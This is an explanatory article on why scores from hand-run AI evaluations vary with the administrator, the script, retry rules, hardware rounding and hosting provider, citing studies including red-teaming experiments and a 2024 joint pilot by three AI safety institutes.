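# Reliability of AI evaluations run by a few human administrators on several machines

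## What a human-run probe measures and what can distort it

An AI evaluation gives an AI system questions or tasks and scores the results. Software runs most large evaluations from start to finish, but people still run some by hand, for example when the test is an open conversation or someone has to reset a robot between attempts. In a hand-run evaluation, the *system* is the AI model or product under test, with its version and settings fixed. A *probe* is one test item: a question, a task or a scripted conversation. The *administrator* is the person who runs the probe, and the *machine* is the hardware and software on which it runs. A *session* is one run of one probe on one system, by one administrator on one machine, and a *transcript* is the complete record of a session.

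Suppose system A averages 72 points out of 100 over 40 probes and system B averages 66. Administrator 1 ran every session with A on machine 1, a new office computer. Administrator 2 ran every session with B on machine 2, an older laptop with a poor connection. When an answer broke off halfway, administrator 1 tried again and administrator 2 recorded the partial answer. The six-point gap may reflect a difference between the systems, or it may be an *administration artefact*, a difference in scores that comes from who ran the sessions or where. The 80 scores are not enough to tell which, because system, administrator and machine always changed together, making them what statisticians call *confounded*.

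### Running, setting up and scoring

In such an evaluation, one person often runs the session, chooses the settings and scores the finished transcript. Running a session means presenting the probe and deciding when to follow up, retry or stop. The settings include the model version, the tools the model may use and the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The person who scores the transcript is called the *rater*.

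The effect of a mistake depends on whether it happens in marking, questioning or setup. An overly generous rater changes the mark but not the transcript, so a second rater can find the error months later. An administrator who rephrases a question changes the transcript, and re-marking cannot recover the answer that the original wording would have produced. Someone who switches on web search for half of the sessions has tested two different systems, because the settings are part of what defines a system.

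*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between generating outputs and evaluating them. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The Network advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for all models. How strictly they should fix prompts and settings depends on the evaluation's purpose. For example, a team that wants each model's best performance may have to prompt each one differently. This guidance covers only evaluations with automatic grading. When a human administers the evaluation, generating outputs also involves whatever that person decides on the spot.

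The person running a probe can greatly affect what it measures. In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, had human testers converse with AI applications, and seven separate annotators scored 508 dialogues between them. Field testers could send as many messages as they liked until they felt they had the information they needed. Two testers with different amounts of patience would therefore produce quite different dialogues with the same application.

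### Why agreement between raters does not cover this case

The usual check on human judgement is inter-rater reliability, in which several people score the same objects and an agreement coefficient summarises how closely their scores match. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, uses the example of people looking at the same picture and deciding whether it shows a guitar. The post's simplest model of a label consists only of an overall average, the item's own value, a steady bias for each labeller and some noise.

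When two administrators give the same probe to the same system, each produces a new transcript, so their scores are for different transcripts. If one session scores 80 and the other 60, the 20-point difference combines the effects of the model's randomness, how each administrator handled the session, the two machines and the scoring.

In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026), three users put nine questions about bone stress injuries to five chatbots in identical words. Each user had a separate device and a new account or a private browser window. Two reviewers compared the three answers to each question and rated their consistency from 1 to 3. The averages ranged from 1.89 for Microsoft Copilot to 2.56 for ChatGPT. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.95 on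 a scale where 1 is complete agreement, so they saw much the same differences between the answers. But the coefficient doesn't show what caused those differences, because every change of user was also a change of device and a newly generated answer. The users probably contributed little, since they asked no follow-up questions, but the design cannot confirm this.

Medicine has long had the same difficulty, because a diagnosis depends on the interview as well as on the judgement that follows. In 11 of the 15 studies covered by *A Systematic Review of Sleep–Wake Disorder Diagnostic Criteria Reliability Studies*, clinicians interviewed each patient more than once, and in seven of those studies two interviewers each reached a diagnosis from their own interview. In *The Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women for DSM‐5 and ICD‐11*, two diagnosticians separately interviewed the same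 standardised patient, a person trained to portray a set case, and two others independently scored a video of one of the interviews. The two who watched the video could disagree only over scoring, whereas the interviewers could also disagree because their interviews differed. An AI evaluation can use the same method with little extra work if a second rater scores the stored transcripts and the team compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement between sessions.

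### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by JCGM, defines two sets of conditions for repeating a measurement. Repeatability conditions require the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeats over a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM adds that a specification should state what changed and what did not, as far as is practical. For probes, *repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same administrator repeats the same session on the same machine, and *reproducibility* is how closely they agree when the administrator, the machine or both change.

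*Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), Part 1 of ISO 5725, treats repeatability and reproducibility conditions as the two ends of a range, with the least variation under repeatability conditions and the most under reproducibility conditions. Intermediate conditions lie between them, such as a new administrator using the same machine. This example is useful because it rules out a change of machine as the cause of any extra variation.

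ISO also assumes that every measurement is of the identical item, which is only loosely true of hand-run probes. A language model usually samples a new answer each time, and the International Network warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Poor repeatability may therefore come from the system rather than the testing.

The item being tested can change between measurements. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects seven weighings of a neck ring in the British Museum, which ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams. Most of the difference came from a treatment in 1991 that removed dirt and corrosion. A chatbot can similarly change during an evaluation if its provider updates it. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026) lists hidden system prompts, safety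 tuning and retrieval features among the things that can alter a chatbot's answers, and the administrator may never see any of them.

Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, as a baseline. If administrator 1's repeats of a session spread over 15 points, a 10-point difference from administrator 2 is not evidence that the administrators differ. The repeats also have to be genuine. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models scored the same answers several times, but a gateway at first returned stored, byte-identical replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the models look almost perfectly consistent.

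Repeatability and reproducibility are both aspects of *reliability*, the consistency of a measurement. *Validity* is whether the score reflects what the team set out to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Similarly, three administrators who all give the same hint will agree with one another but overrate the system. Models can also be consistently wrong. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude gave the same answer for the stage of gum disease in all three sessions for 92 of 105 cases, but seven of those 92 answers were wrong.

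### Noise that averages out and bias that stays

Random noise raises some scores and lowers others, so averaging over more sessions reduces its effect. Averaging doesn't reduce a steady bias, because it shifts every score in the same direction.

Some invented figures for the evaluation of A and B show the difference. Let A's true lead be 2 points. Let administrator 1 get 3 points more than administrator 2 from any system, and let machine 1 add 1 point over machine 2. The expected gap is then 6 points, however many sessions the team runs. Let the noise in a single session have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 40 sessions per system, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is

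$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{40}+\frac{20^2}{40}} \approx 4.5 .$$

For an observed gap of 6, the usual 95% interval is about −3 to 15, which includes the true lead of 2. With 4,000 sessions per system, the standard error drops to about 0.45 and the interval narrows to 5.1–6.9, which excludes the true lead.

Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that when language models score an evaluation, the choice of judge and prompt wording adds error that more test items do not reduce. As the number of items grows, ordinary 95% confidence intervals therefore contain the true value less and less often. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

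Good repeatability does not protect a probe from distortion by wording. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026), estimates from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats of the same prompts correlated at 0.98, while estimates from different wordings correlated at only 0.53 on average. An administrator who asks follow-up questions in their own words is in effect changing the wording of the probe.

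Whether a bias is steady depends on what the team repeats. Administrator 1's generosity is the same in all of their sessions, so repeating those sessions would not average it out. Averaging across 20 administrators would remove much of it, but a team of two or three cannot count on that.

### The score as a sum

Suppose the team enlarges the evaluation to 2 systems, 3 administrators and 4 machines, with the same 40 probes. Each session receives a score from 0 to 100 and a pass or fail. Running every combination once, called a *crossed design*, takes 2 × 3 × 4 × 40 = 960 sessions. At 15 minutes each, that is 240 hours of work, or 80 hours per administrator.

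The basic model in ISO's standard splits a result into a general mean, a bias that belongs to the laboratory and an error. A laboratory bundles its people with its instruments, however, and a team that wants to tell them apart needs more terms. In the notation that Anand uses for systems, items and judges, the score of a session with system *s*, administrator *a*, machine *m* and probe *p* is

$$Y_{samp} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_a + \nu_m + \nu_p + \nu_{sa} + \nu_{sm} + \nu_{sp} + \nu_{am} + \nu_{ap} + \nu_{mp} + e_{samp} .$$

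Terms with two letters in the index are *interactions*, effects that depend on a combination.

| Term | In words |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall mean of all sessions |
| ν<sub>s</sub> | System: how far this system lies above or below the mean. The evaluation exists to compare this term for A and B |
| ν<sub>a</sub> | Administrator: how much higher or lower scores run in this person's sessions, whatever the system. It includes leniency in marking if administrators score their own transcripts |
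| ν<sub>m</sub> | Machine: the same for this machine |
| ν<sub>p</sub> | Probe: how easy or hard this probe is for everyone |
| ν<sub>sa</sub> | System and administrator: one person knows how to coax better answers out of A only |
| ν<sub>sm</sub> | System and machine: B times out on the slow laptop and A does not |
| ν<sub>sp</sub> | System and probe: A happens to be strong on this probe |
| ν<sub>am</sub> | Administrator and machine: one person makes more slips on an unfamiliar computer |
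| ν<sub>ap</sub> | Administrator and probe: one person gives more help on topics they know well |
| ν<sub>mp</sub> | Machine and probe: a probe with a large file fails where memory is short |
| e<sub>samp</sub> | The remainder: combinations of three or four factors, plus chance variation from run to run |

In the comparison of 72 points with 66, each system had its own administrator and machine, so only the overall mean and the probe term cancel. The probe term cancels because both systems faced the same 40 probes. In the crossed design, every administrator, machine and probe counts equally towards both averages, so all terms without an *s* in the index cancel. The interactions with the system and the remainder stay. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction between effects that change the order of the scores and effects that shift them all. The shifts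 matter when the question is whether A reaches 70 points, not just whether A beats B.

The interaction between system and administrator is a particular concern because adding probes does not reduce it. Anand shows that the variance from the corresponding interaction between systems and judges shrinks with more judges but not with more items. Under the scoring protocol of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77, and a single judge could not have reached a slightly higher target with any number of items. The same algebra applies to people who run sessions, but Anand's judges are language models that score finished answers, so these figures are weak evidence about human administrators.

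With only one session per combination, the team's 960 sessions cannot separate chance variation from higher-order interactions among the factors, because both fall into the residual variation. Separating them requires repeated sessions, so Anand ran every combination three times. Running each combination twice would bring the team's total to 1,920 sessions.

A pass-or-fail result takes only two values, so it does not fit the sum directly. Stanford AIMS Lab instead adds up the effects on the log-odds of success, which is the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, on a logarithmic scale. These results are also noisy. If a system has an even chance of passing each probe, the pass rate over 40 sessions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even when administrators and machines have no effect.

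## Standardising what administrators do

Statistical analysis can estimate how much administrators change the scores, but reducing that effect before the first session usually takes less work. To do this, a team can list the decisions administrators make during a session and standardise as many of them as the purpose of the evaluation allows.

### Decisions that change a result

Probe wording is the easiest decision to standardise, because administrators can paste it from a shared file. Follow-up questions are harder, because an administrator usually decides on them after reading the answer. Suppose system A answers 60% of the probes correctly, and asking "Are you sure?" makes it correct a quarter of its wrong answers and abandon a tenth of its right ones. An administrator who asks only after wrong answers raises the score to 70%, while one who asks after every answer raises it to 64%. The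 question works as a hint when it follows only wrong answers, even though it contains no information about the subject.

Retries can have a larger effect. If a system passes a probe with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A system with a 60% chance of passing on each attempt reaches 84% with one retry. If administrator 1 retries system A's failures once and administrator 2 never retries system B's, two such systems end up 24 points apart despite being equally good. Giving both systems the same number of retries is fairer but still changes the comparison. With one retry each, pass rates of 60% and 70% become 84% and 91%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

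Stopping time matters for the same reason, since a longer conversation gives a system more chances to succeed or, in a safety test, to misbehave. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to elicit harmful answers from language models in sessions of about 45 minutes. Each attempt took between 1 and 26 turns, with a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 6.0. These figures do not separate differences between testers from differences between one tester's attempts.

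Differences in prompting effort are harder to see in the results. An administrator who uses A every day may know which phrasing suits it and spend ten minutes improving the prompt for A but only two on the prompt for B, which raises only A's score. Settings can also differ unintentionally. For example, one administrator's account may let a chatbot draw on earlier conversations while another's does not.

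Many teams decide how to handle technical failures only when the first one happens. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the program that ran the tests did not retry when Claude's provider returned an overload error, so Claude's reported completion rate was lower than the model itself would have achieved. In the comparison of A and B, suppose that 4 of B's 40 sessions fail for technical reasons and the other 36 average 66 points. B's score is 66 if the team excludes the failures and 59.4 if it counts them as zero.

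Expectations can influence all of these choices. An administrator who thinks system A is better than system B may treat a strange answer from A as a misunderstanding and rephrase the question, but record a similar answer from B as a failure. *The matter of assessor variance in early childhood education* found that differences between assessors accounted for substantially more of the variation in young children's scores when teachers did the testing than when outsiders did. Teachers usually know the children and have expectations of them, but their training may also differ from that of outside assessors, so the finding does not isolate the effect of expectations. The most direct remedy is to hide the system's identity from administrators where possible.

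### The 2024 pilot by three institutes

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. The pilot was a project of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model. Their experts met weekly and documented their choices of settings and prompts.

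On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the code extracted the final answer from a reply (output parsing) and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Either can turn a correct answer into a recorded error, for instance by cutting off a reply before the model reaches its answer. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US's 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%.

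The US and UK teams reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points on their GSM8K scores. These margins did not reflect a 6-point error in the procedure, which the teams found only because they had results to compare and had kept their logs.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here the teams wrote different prompts to see how much prompting mattered.

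| Team | Examples in the prompt | Reasoning written out | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The US team also spent extra time optimising its prompts for this benchmark. Its lead of 9.4 points over the UK therefore combines written-out reasoning, more detailed instructions and more effort, and the pilot cannot say how much each contributed. (Only the US team ran the third benchmark, a multilingual test, so it offers no comparison.)

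These were teams running code rather than individuals holding conversations, and the SQuAD2.0 gap was partly intentional, so it does not estimate how much three colleagues with the same script would differ. The GSM8K gap is closer to that situation because nobody had planned it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes discussed remedies including preregistration, in which teams agree on their methods before they collect any data.

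### How much human testers differ

Most evidence on people who probe models by hand comes from *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who carried out 38,961 attacks on language models of three sizes and four types. They assigned the models at random, and the workers did not know which model they were talking to.

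The analysis gave each worker a random intercept, a personal offset like the administrator term in the sum for a session's score. Some workers were particularly effective, but the main conclusions about the models still held after the researchers allowed for differences between workers.

A team of three cannot expect the same protection. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, which is still enough people for many individual differences to average out. The analysis also had no interaction term for a worker who was effective against only one model. Incentives mattered too, since most workers received a fixed payment for each set of five conversations, and some reused a simple template to produce many low-quality attacks. Administrators with a daily quota of sessions may be tempted to take similar shortcuts.

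Little recent research directly compares individual human testers, but *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models in the human roles. Seven models each served as probe writer and as judge, and all 49 pairings of writer and judge were run against the same target model. The choice of probe writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge for 5.6%.

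Much of that contrast comes from one model, GPT. When GPT wrote the probes, the target failed 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% to 25.8% for the other six writers. Without GPT as a probe writer, the same calculation on the published failure rates gives about 40% for the writer and 22% for the judge. The writer still matters more, which suggests that a team should standardise its questioning as well as its scoring. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is among people, and each judge's verdicts also influenced which probes came next.

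### How instructions shape what testers find

Testers also differ because they receive different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) begins with a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, use of examples, definitions of harm and time limits, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

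The researchers then measured the effect of some of these differences in a simulation. They took five instruction texts from real exercises with human testers and adapted each to three areas of risk at three levels of precision, producing 45 sets of instructions. One AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran every attack against five target models, for 22,500 attempts. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and 20,812 of the results were usable.

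| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of the target behaviour | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Precision of the named risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The evidence on precision is the strongest of the four, because the researchers varied precision themselves. Examples and definitions came with the original texts. With only five texts, the apparent effects of examples and definitions could be due to other differences between the texts.

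In a statistical model of the results, a typical change in the area of risk multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. The kind of risk testers were asked to look for therefore mattered almost as much as the system they tested. All the factors in the statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation between individual attacks.

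The same change in instructions affected the targets differently, which is the most important result for comparing systems. In one area of risk, attacks under the least precise instructions succeeded 26.6% of the time against Mistral-Small and 23.8% against an older Mistral model. Under the most precise instructions, the rates were 21.4% and 9.7%. The change in instructions alone widened the gap between the two systems from about 3 percentage points to about 12. Having all administrators use one wording removes a difference between them, but the gap they measure may hold only for that wording. A team can guard against this by preparing two or three versions of each probe and using them equally often with both systems.

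No people took part in the simulation. Human testers might skim long instructions, ask for clarification or fall back on their own habits, so the percentages do not apply directly to them.

### Examiner effects in psychological testing

Psychologists have studied the people who give tests for much longer. In a verbal learning test, for example, an examiner reads out a list of words and the participant recalls as many as possible. *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study in which seven examiners, all with doctoral-level training, tested demographically similar groups. Average scores differed by nearly one standard deviation between examiners. Possible reasons include accent, reading speed, accuracy in recording answers and the ability to get participants to try hard. In another study, the differences were smaller with recorded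 word lists but still significant. Standardising the wording and delivery of a probe is therefore likely to help, but differences due to the rest of the interaction may remain.

Trained examiners also make more mistakes than their supervisors might expect. Loe, Kadlubek and Marks (2007), in *Administration and Scoring Errors on the WISC-IV among Graduate Student Examiners*, checked 51 records of children's intelligence tests given by students in training and found errors in 98% of them, with an average of 25.8 errors per record.

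Differences in scores between administrators can be small when software controls most of the procedure. *Telehealth enabled neuropsychological testing (TENT)* compared 458 assessments by examiners with postgraduate training in neuropsychology and 525 by examiners without it, and found that scores on the digital tests were practically equivalent. The comparison used group averages, so individual examiners within each group may still have differed. *Validation of the competitive attention test* also found stable scores across examiners, apart from moderate differences in how much reaction times varied, which disappeared after the first block of trials. The researchers thought the pace of the instructions might explain these differences.

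Pasted text has no accent or reading speed, which gives AI evaluations one advantage over these tests. But administrators have more freedom in a long conversation than with a word list, so a script is most useful there.

### Writing the script

A script needs the exact opening text of each probe and a list of *permitted branches*, the only departures an administrator may make. Each branch needs a trigger that two people would recognise in the same way, such as "the reply contains no number" rather than "the answer is unclear", which leaves the decision to the administrator. In the word-list test by Woods and colleagues, for example, if a participant says nothing for 30 seconds, the examiner asks whether they remember any more words.

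For the evaluation of A and B, the branches could look like this:

| What happens | What the administrator does |
|---|---|
| The system asks for clarification | Pastes the clarification prepared for that probe, once |
| The reply breaks off in mid-sentence | Pastes "Please continue", once |
| The system refuses | Records the refusal and does not rephrase |
| The system gives a wrong answer | Gives no reaction and goes on to the next scripted turn |
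| An error message appears, or nothing happens for three minutes | Restarts the session, at most twice |
| The administrator pastes the wrong text | Stops, marks the session void and starts again |
| The system has answered the last scripted turn, or 15 minutes have passed | Ends the session |

The script also needs a list of settings to check before each session, including the model version, the available tools, the maximum length of replies and whether the system can see earlier conversations. Something will eventually happen that the table does not cover, so the administrator needs a default, such as keeping to the scripted text and making a note. If the team adds a branch, it gives the script a new version number and starts using it for both systems at the same point. If the change is likely to affect scores, the team has to repeat the earlier sessions.

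### Deciding on retries and exclusions in advance

Rules for retries and exclusions have to exist before anyone sees a score, or people can choose the rule that favours the result they expect. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats preregistration as best practice, with the team documenting, reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before it starts setting up the model for testing.

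A good exclusion rule lets administrators repeat a session because something went wrong in running it, such as a power cut or a wrongly pasted prompt, but never because of how good the answer was. Whether to retry after a provider error depends on what the team is testing. If it is testing a model, a retry after an overload is reasonable, because the overload has little to do with the model. The overload should count in a test of a product as customers experience it, since it is part of the product's performance.

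Some sessions will still fail after the last permitted retry. The team can report the result twice, once without these sessions and once with a score of zero for each. If A leads B in both versions, the choice between them does not affect the ranking. The report should also give the number of retries and exclusions for each system, because 12 exclusions for B and one for A would be a warning sign even under a fair rule.

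### Practice, logs and observation

Before the real sessions, all administrators run the same few practice probes on both systems. With five probes, three administrators and two systems, this takes 30 sessions, or about two and a half hours per person. They then read one another's transcripts to find where they acted differently, since each difference points to a gap in the script. The practice probes should not be among the 40 that count, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that adjusting prompts on the items used for the final results is one of the most serious mistakes in this kind of work.

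Medical research offers stricter examples of training. *Optimizing Detection and Prediction of Cognitive Function in Multiple Sclerosis* (Kratz, Ehde and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-site study in which every examiner had to pass a certification process. *Expressive language sampling as a source of outcome measures for treatment studies* describes a procedure even closer to a hand-run AI evaluation, because the examiners held conversations with the participants. Examiners at five sites read manuals, watched recordings of example sessions and practised. To qualify, they had to carry out 90% of the critical steps correctly. After the training, the researchers checked 13 randomly selected sessions. An AI team can make a checklist of the critical steps in its script and require each administrator to reach a set score on it in the practice round.

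Administrators keep a log of every session, including void ones. Each entry should list the administrator, the machine, the system and its version, the probe, the script version, the settings, the start and end times, every branch and retry, and any departure from the script. Software can fill in most of these fields, and automatic entries are more reliable than entries written from memory at the end of the day. The full transcript should be kept with the log because it is the only way to check whether the administrator noted every departure.

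People also drift from a script as it becomes routine, so someone should observe sessions or check recordings throughout the evaluation. Choosing these sessions at random prevents administrators from preparing for the check. In the full design with 960 sessions, checking 5% means reading 48 transcripts, or 16 per administrator. Sixteen transcripts are enough to catch a frequent habit but not an occasional one. If an administrator makes no mistakes in 16 randomly chosen sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit for their rate of faulty sessions is still about 17%.

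### What strict scripts suppress

Strict scripts make scores comparable partly by stopping testers from using their skill. Serious failures often come to light when a good tester follows up an odd answer. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions fairly open to encourage creativity, and admitted that they did not know how to strike the right balance.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest how much a fixed script can miss. When seven judges scored the target's answers to a fixed set of prompts, they found failures in 0% to 5.5% of cases. When other models wrote new probes in response to earlier results, the failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of method may also change which system looks better. On instruction following, Claude had a lower average risk score than Kimi with fixed prompts (0.07 against 0.52) but a higher one with adaptive probes (1.60 against 0.17). The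 two methods used different tests, possibly of different difficulty, so this reversal is only suggestive.

Adaptive probing has the opposite weakness, because the failure rate it finds depends heavily on who is searching. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rate does not estimate how often failures happen in real use.

The script should therefore be strict for questions such as whether A scores higher than B, but a strict script gives false reassurance on questions such as how badly A can fail. To find each system's best performance, the team can standardise the effort instead of the wording, for example by allowing 30 minutes and ten drafts to develop each system's prompt.

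Teams that want to answer more than one of these questions can split the work into phases. The administrators first run the scripted sessions, which provide the comparison. They then probe both systems freely and report those findings separately from the scores. The most revealing findings can become scripted probes in the next evaluation. But a probe developed against system A exploits A's particular weaknesses, so using it on both systems favours B. To reduce this bias, every administrator should spend equal time searching each system, and the team should take the same number of new probes from each search.

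## Checking that the machines give comparable results

The machine can change the result even when every administrator follows the script. One session can involve three machines with different functions, and each needs its own check.

| Machine | Its job | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model machine | Computes the model's output | Type of chip, number format, software, limits on reply length |
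| Task machine | Hosts the files, websites or programs that the system works with | Memory, processing power, time limits, network access, missing files |
| Administrator's computer | Sends the probe and shows the reply | App or browser version, account settings, saved memory, location |

One computer can do all three jobs, for instance when an administrator runs a downloaded model on a laptop and lets it edit files there. But if A and B are commercial chatbots, their providers' data centres compute every answer, and the four machines in the example only send and display text. Buying four identical laptops would then not reduce differences in how the models run.

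### How rounding can change an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one, so identical prompts should produce identical answers. They often don't, because of the way computers add:

1. To score each candidate token, the model adds up thousands of products.
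2. The chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions affects the total.
3. That order depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU processes together.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can put the other one first.
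5. The model reads its own output before writing the next token, so one changed token can send the rest of the answer in a different direction.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second step by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Between 1 and 2, BF16 has steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

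One model's answers to the same question diverged where it chose between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have".

### How much rounding changes scores

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the mathematics test AIME'24. Under BF16, its standard deviation across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports this as a variation of up to 9%, but the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. Under FP32, the variation disappeared.

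AIME'24 has 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and the score's standard deviation is about the same as for 30 coin tosses. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording.

Averaging repeated runs also helps. With the temperature raised to 0.7, the standard deviation between configurations on AIME'24 for this model under BF16 was 1.7 points when averaging 16 runs and 0.4 when averaging 64. Under FP32 it was 0.7 with 64 runs, higher than under BF16, so much of the variation remaining at 64 runs probably came from ordinary randomness in sampling the model's words.

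Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the token probabilities rather than the finished text. They ran four models on three NVIDIA chips and one Huawei chip, with 50 runs of each configuration. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The reason is easiest to see when only two tokens compete. If their raw scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

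$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}} .$$

A rounding error that adds 0.1 to the difference in scores moves a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but moves 99% only to 99.1%. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the options were about equally likely. The researchers compared runs on the same chip and found about equal variation on all four chips, which doesn't show that the chips agree with one another.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared chips directly in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. They ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. Under BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. Long answers are more exposed, because each token is another chance to diverge. If changing the GPU flips each token with probability *p*,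 an answer of *L* tokens differs with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

If *p* is 0.3%, which roughly matches the measurements, a 100-token answer has a 26% chance of changing and a 1,000-token answer has a 95% chance. This helps explain why reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, are so unstable.

Cooper and colleagues also wrote software that fixes the order of most additions on every GPU. With it, results differed between GPUs on no more than 0.08% of the problems in any benchmark. But a team can use such software or switch to FP32 only for models it runs itself, and switching to FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time.

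Repeating sessions is more practical for most hand-run evaluations, since there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour system A or system B. A team that runs its own models should also keep the batch size constant. No size is clearly safe, because Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches and Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones.

Some apparent hardware effects are caused by differences in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's prompt template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts got different answers on different GPUs when the answers would otherwise have matched. If machine 1 runs its sessions on Monday and machine 2 on Tuesday, they may send different prompts even though the administrators pasted the same text.

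### Differences between hosting providers

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies offer the same one. They may set it up differently, for example by storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory (quantisation) or by limiting the length of its replies. Unlike rounding differences, these choices can consistently bias the results in one direction.

The research organisation Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the provider as the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed shorter replies than they advertised. One provider did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from the intermediary service,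 so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Newer models had more of these problems than established ones.

If a request still failed after up to three retries, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer. Part of the difference in scores between providers therefore comes from how often each service failed.

Providers do not always publish enough information to predict these effects. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies offering the same number of models can differ in which variants they offer and how much text a model can take in at once. The programmer Simon Willison concluded from an earlier comparison of providers that even knowing the quantisation may not be enough to predict a hosted model's performance.

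Differences can also arise on a team's own equipment. The blogger ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that one model's security test scores differed between two GPUs, sometimes by 10 points or more. The two GPUs also ran different software, so the tests cannot show whether the chip or the software was responsible.
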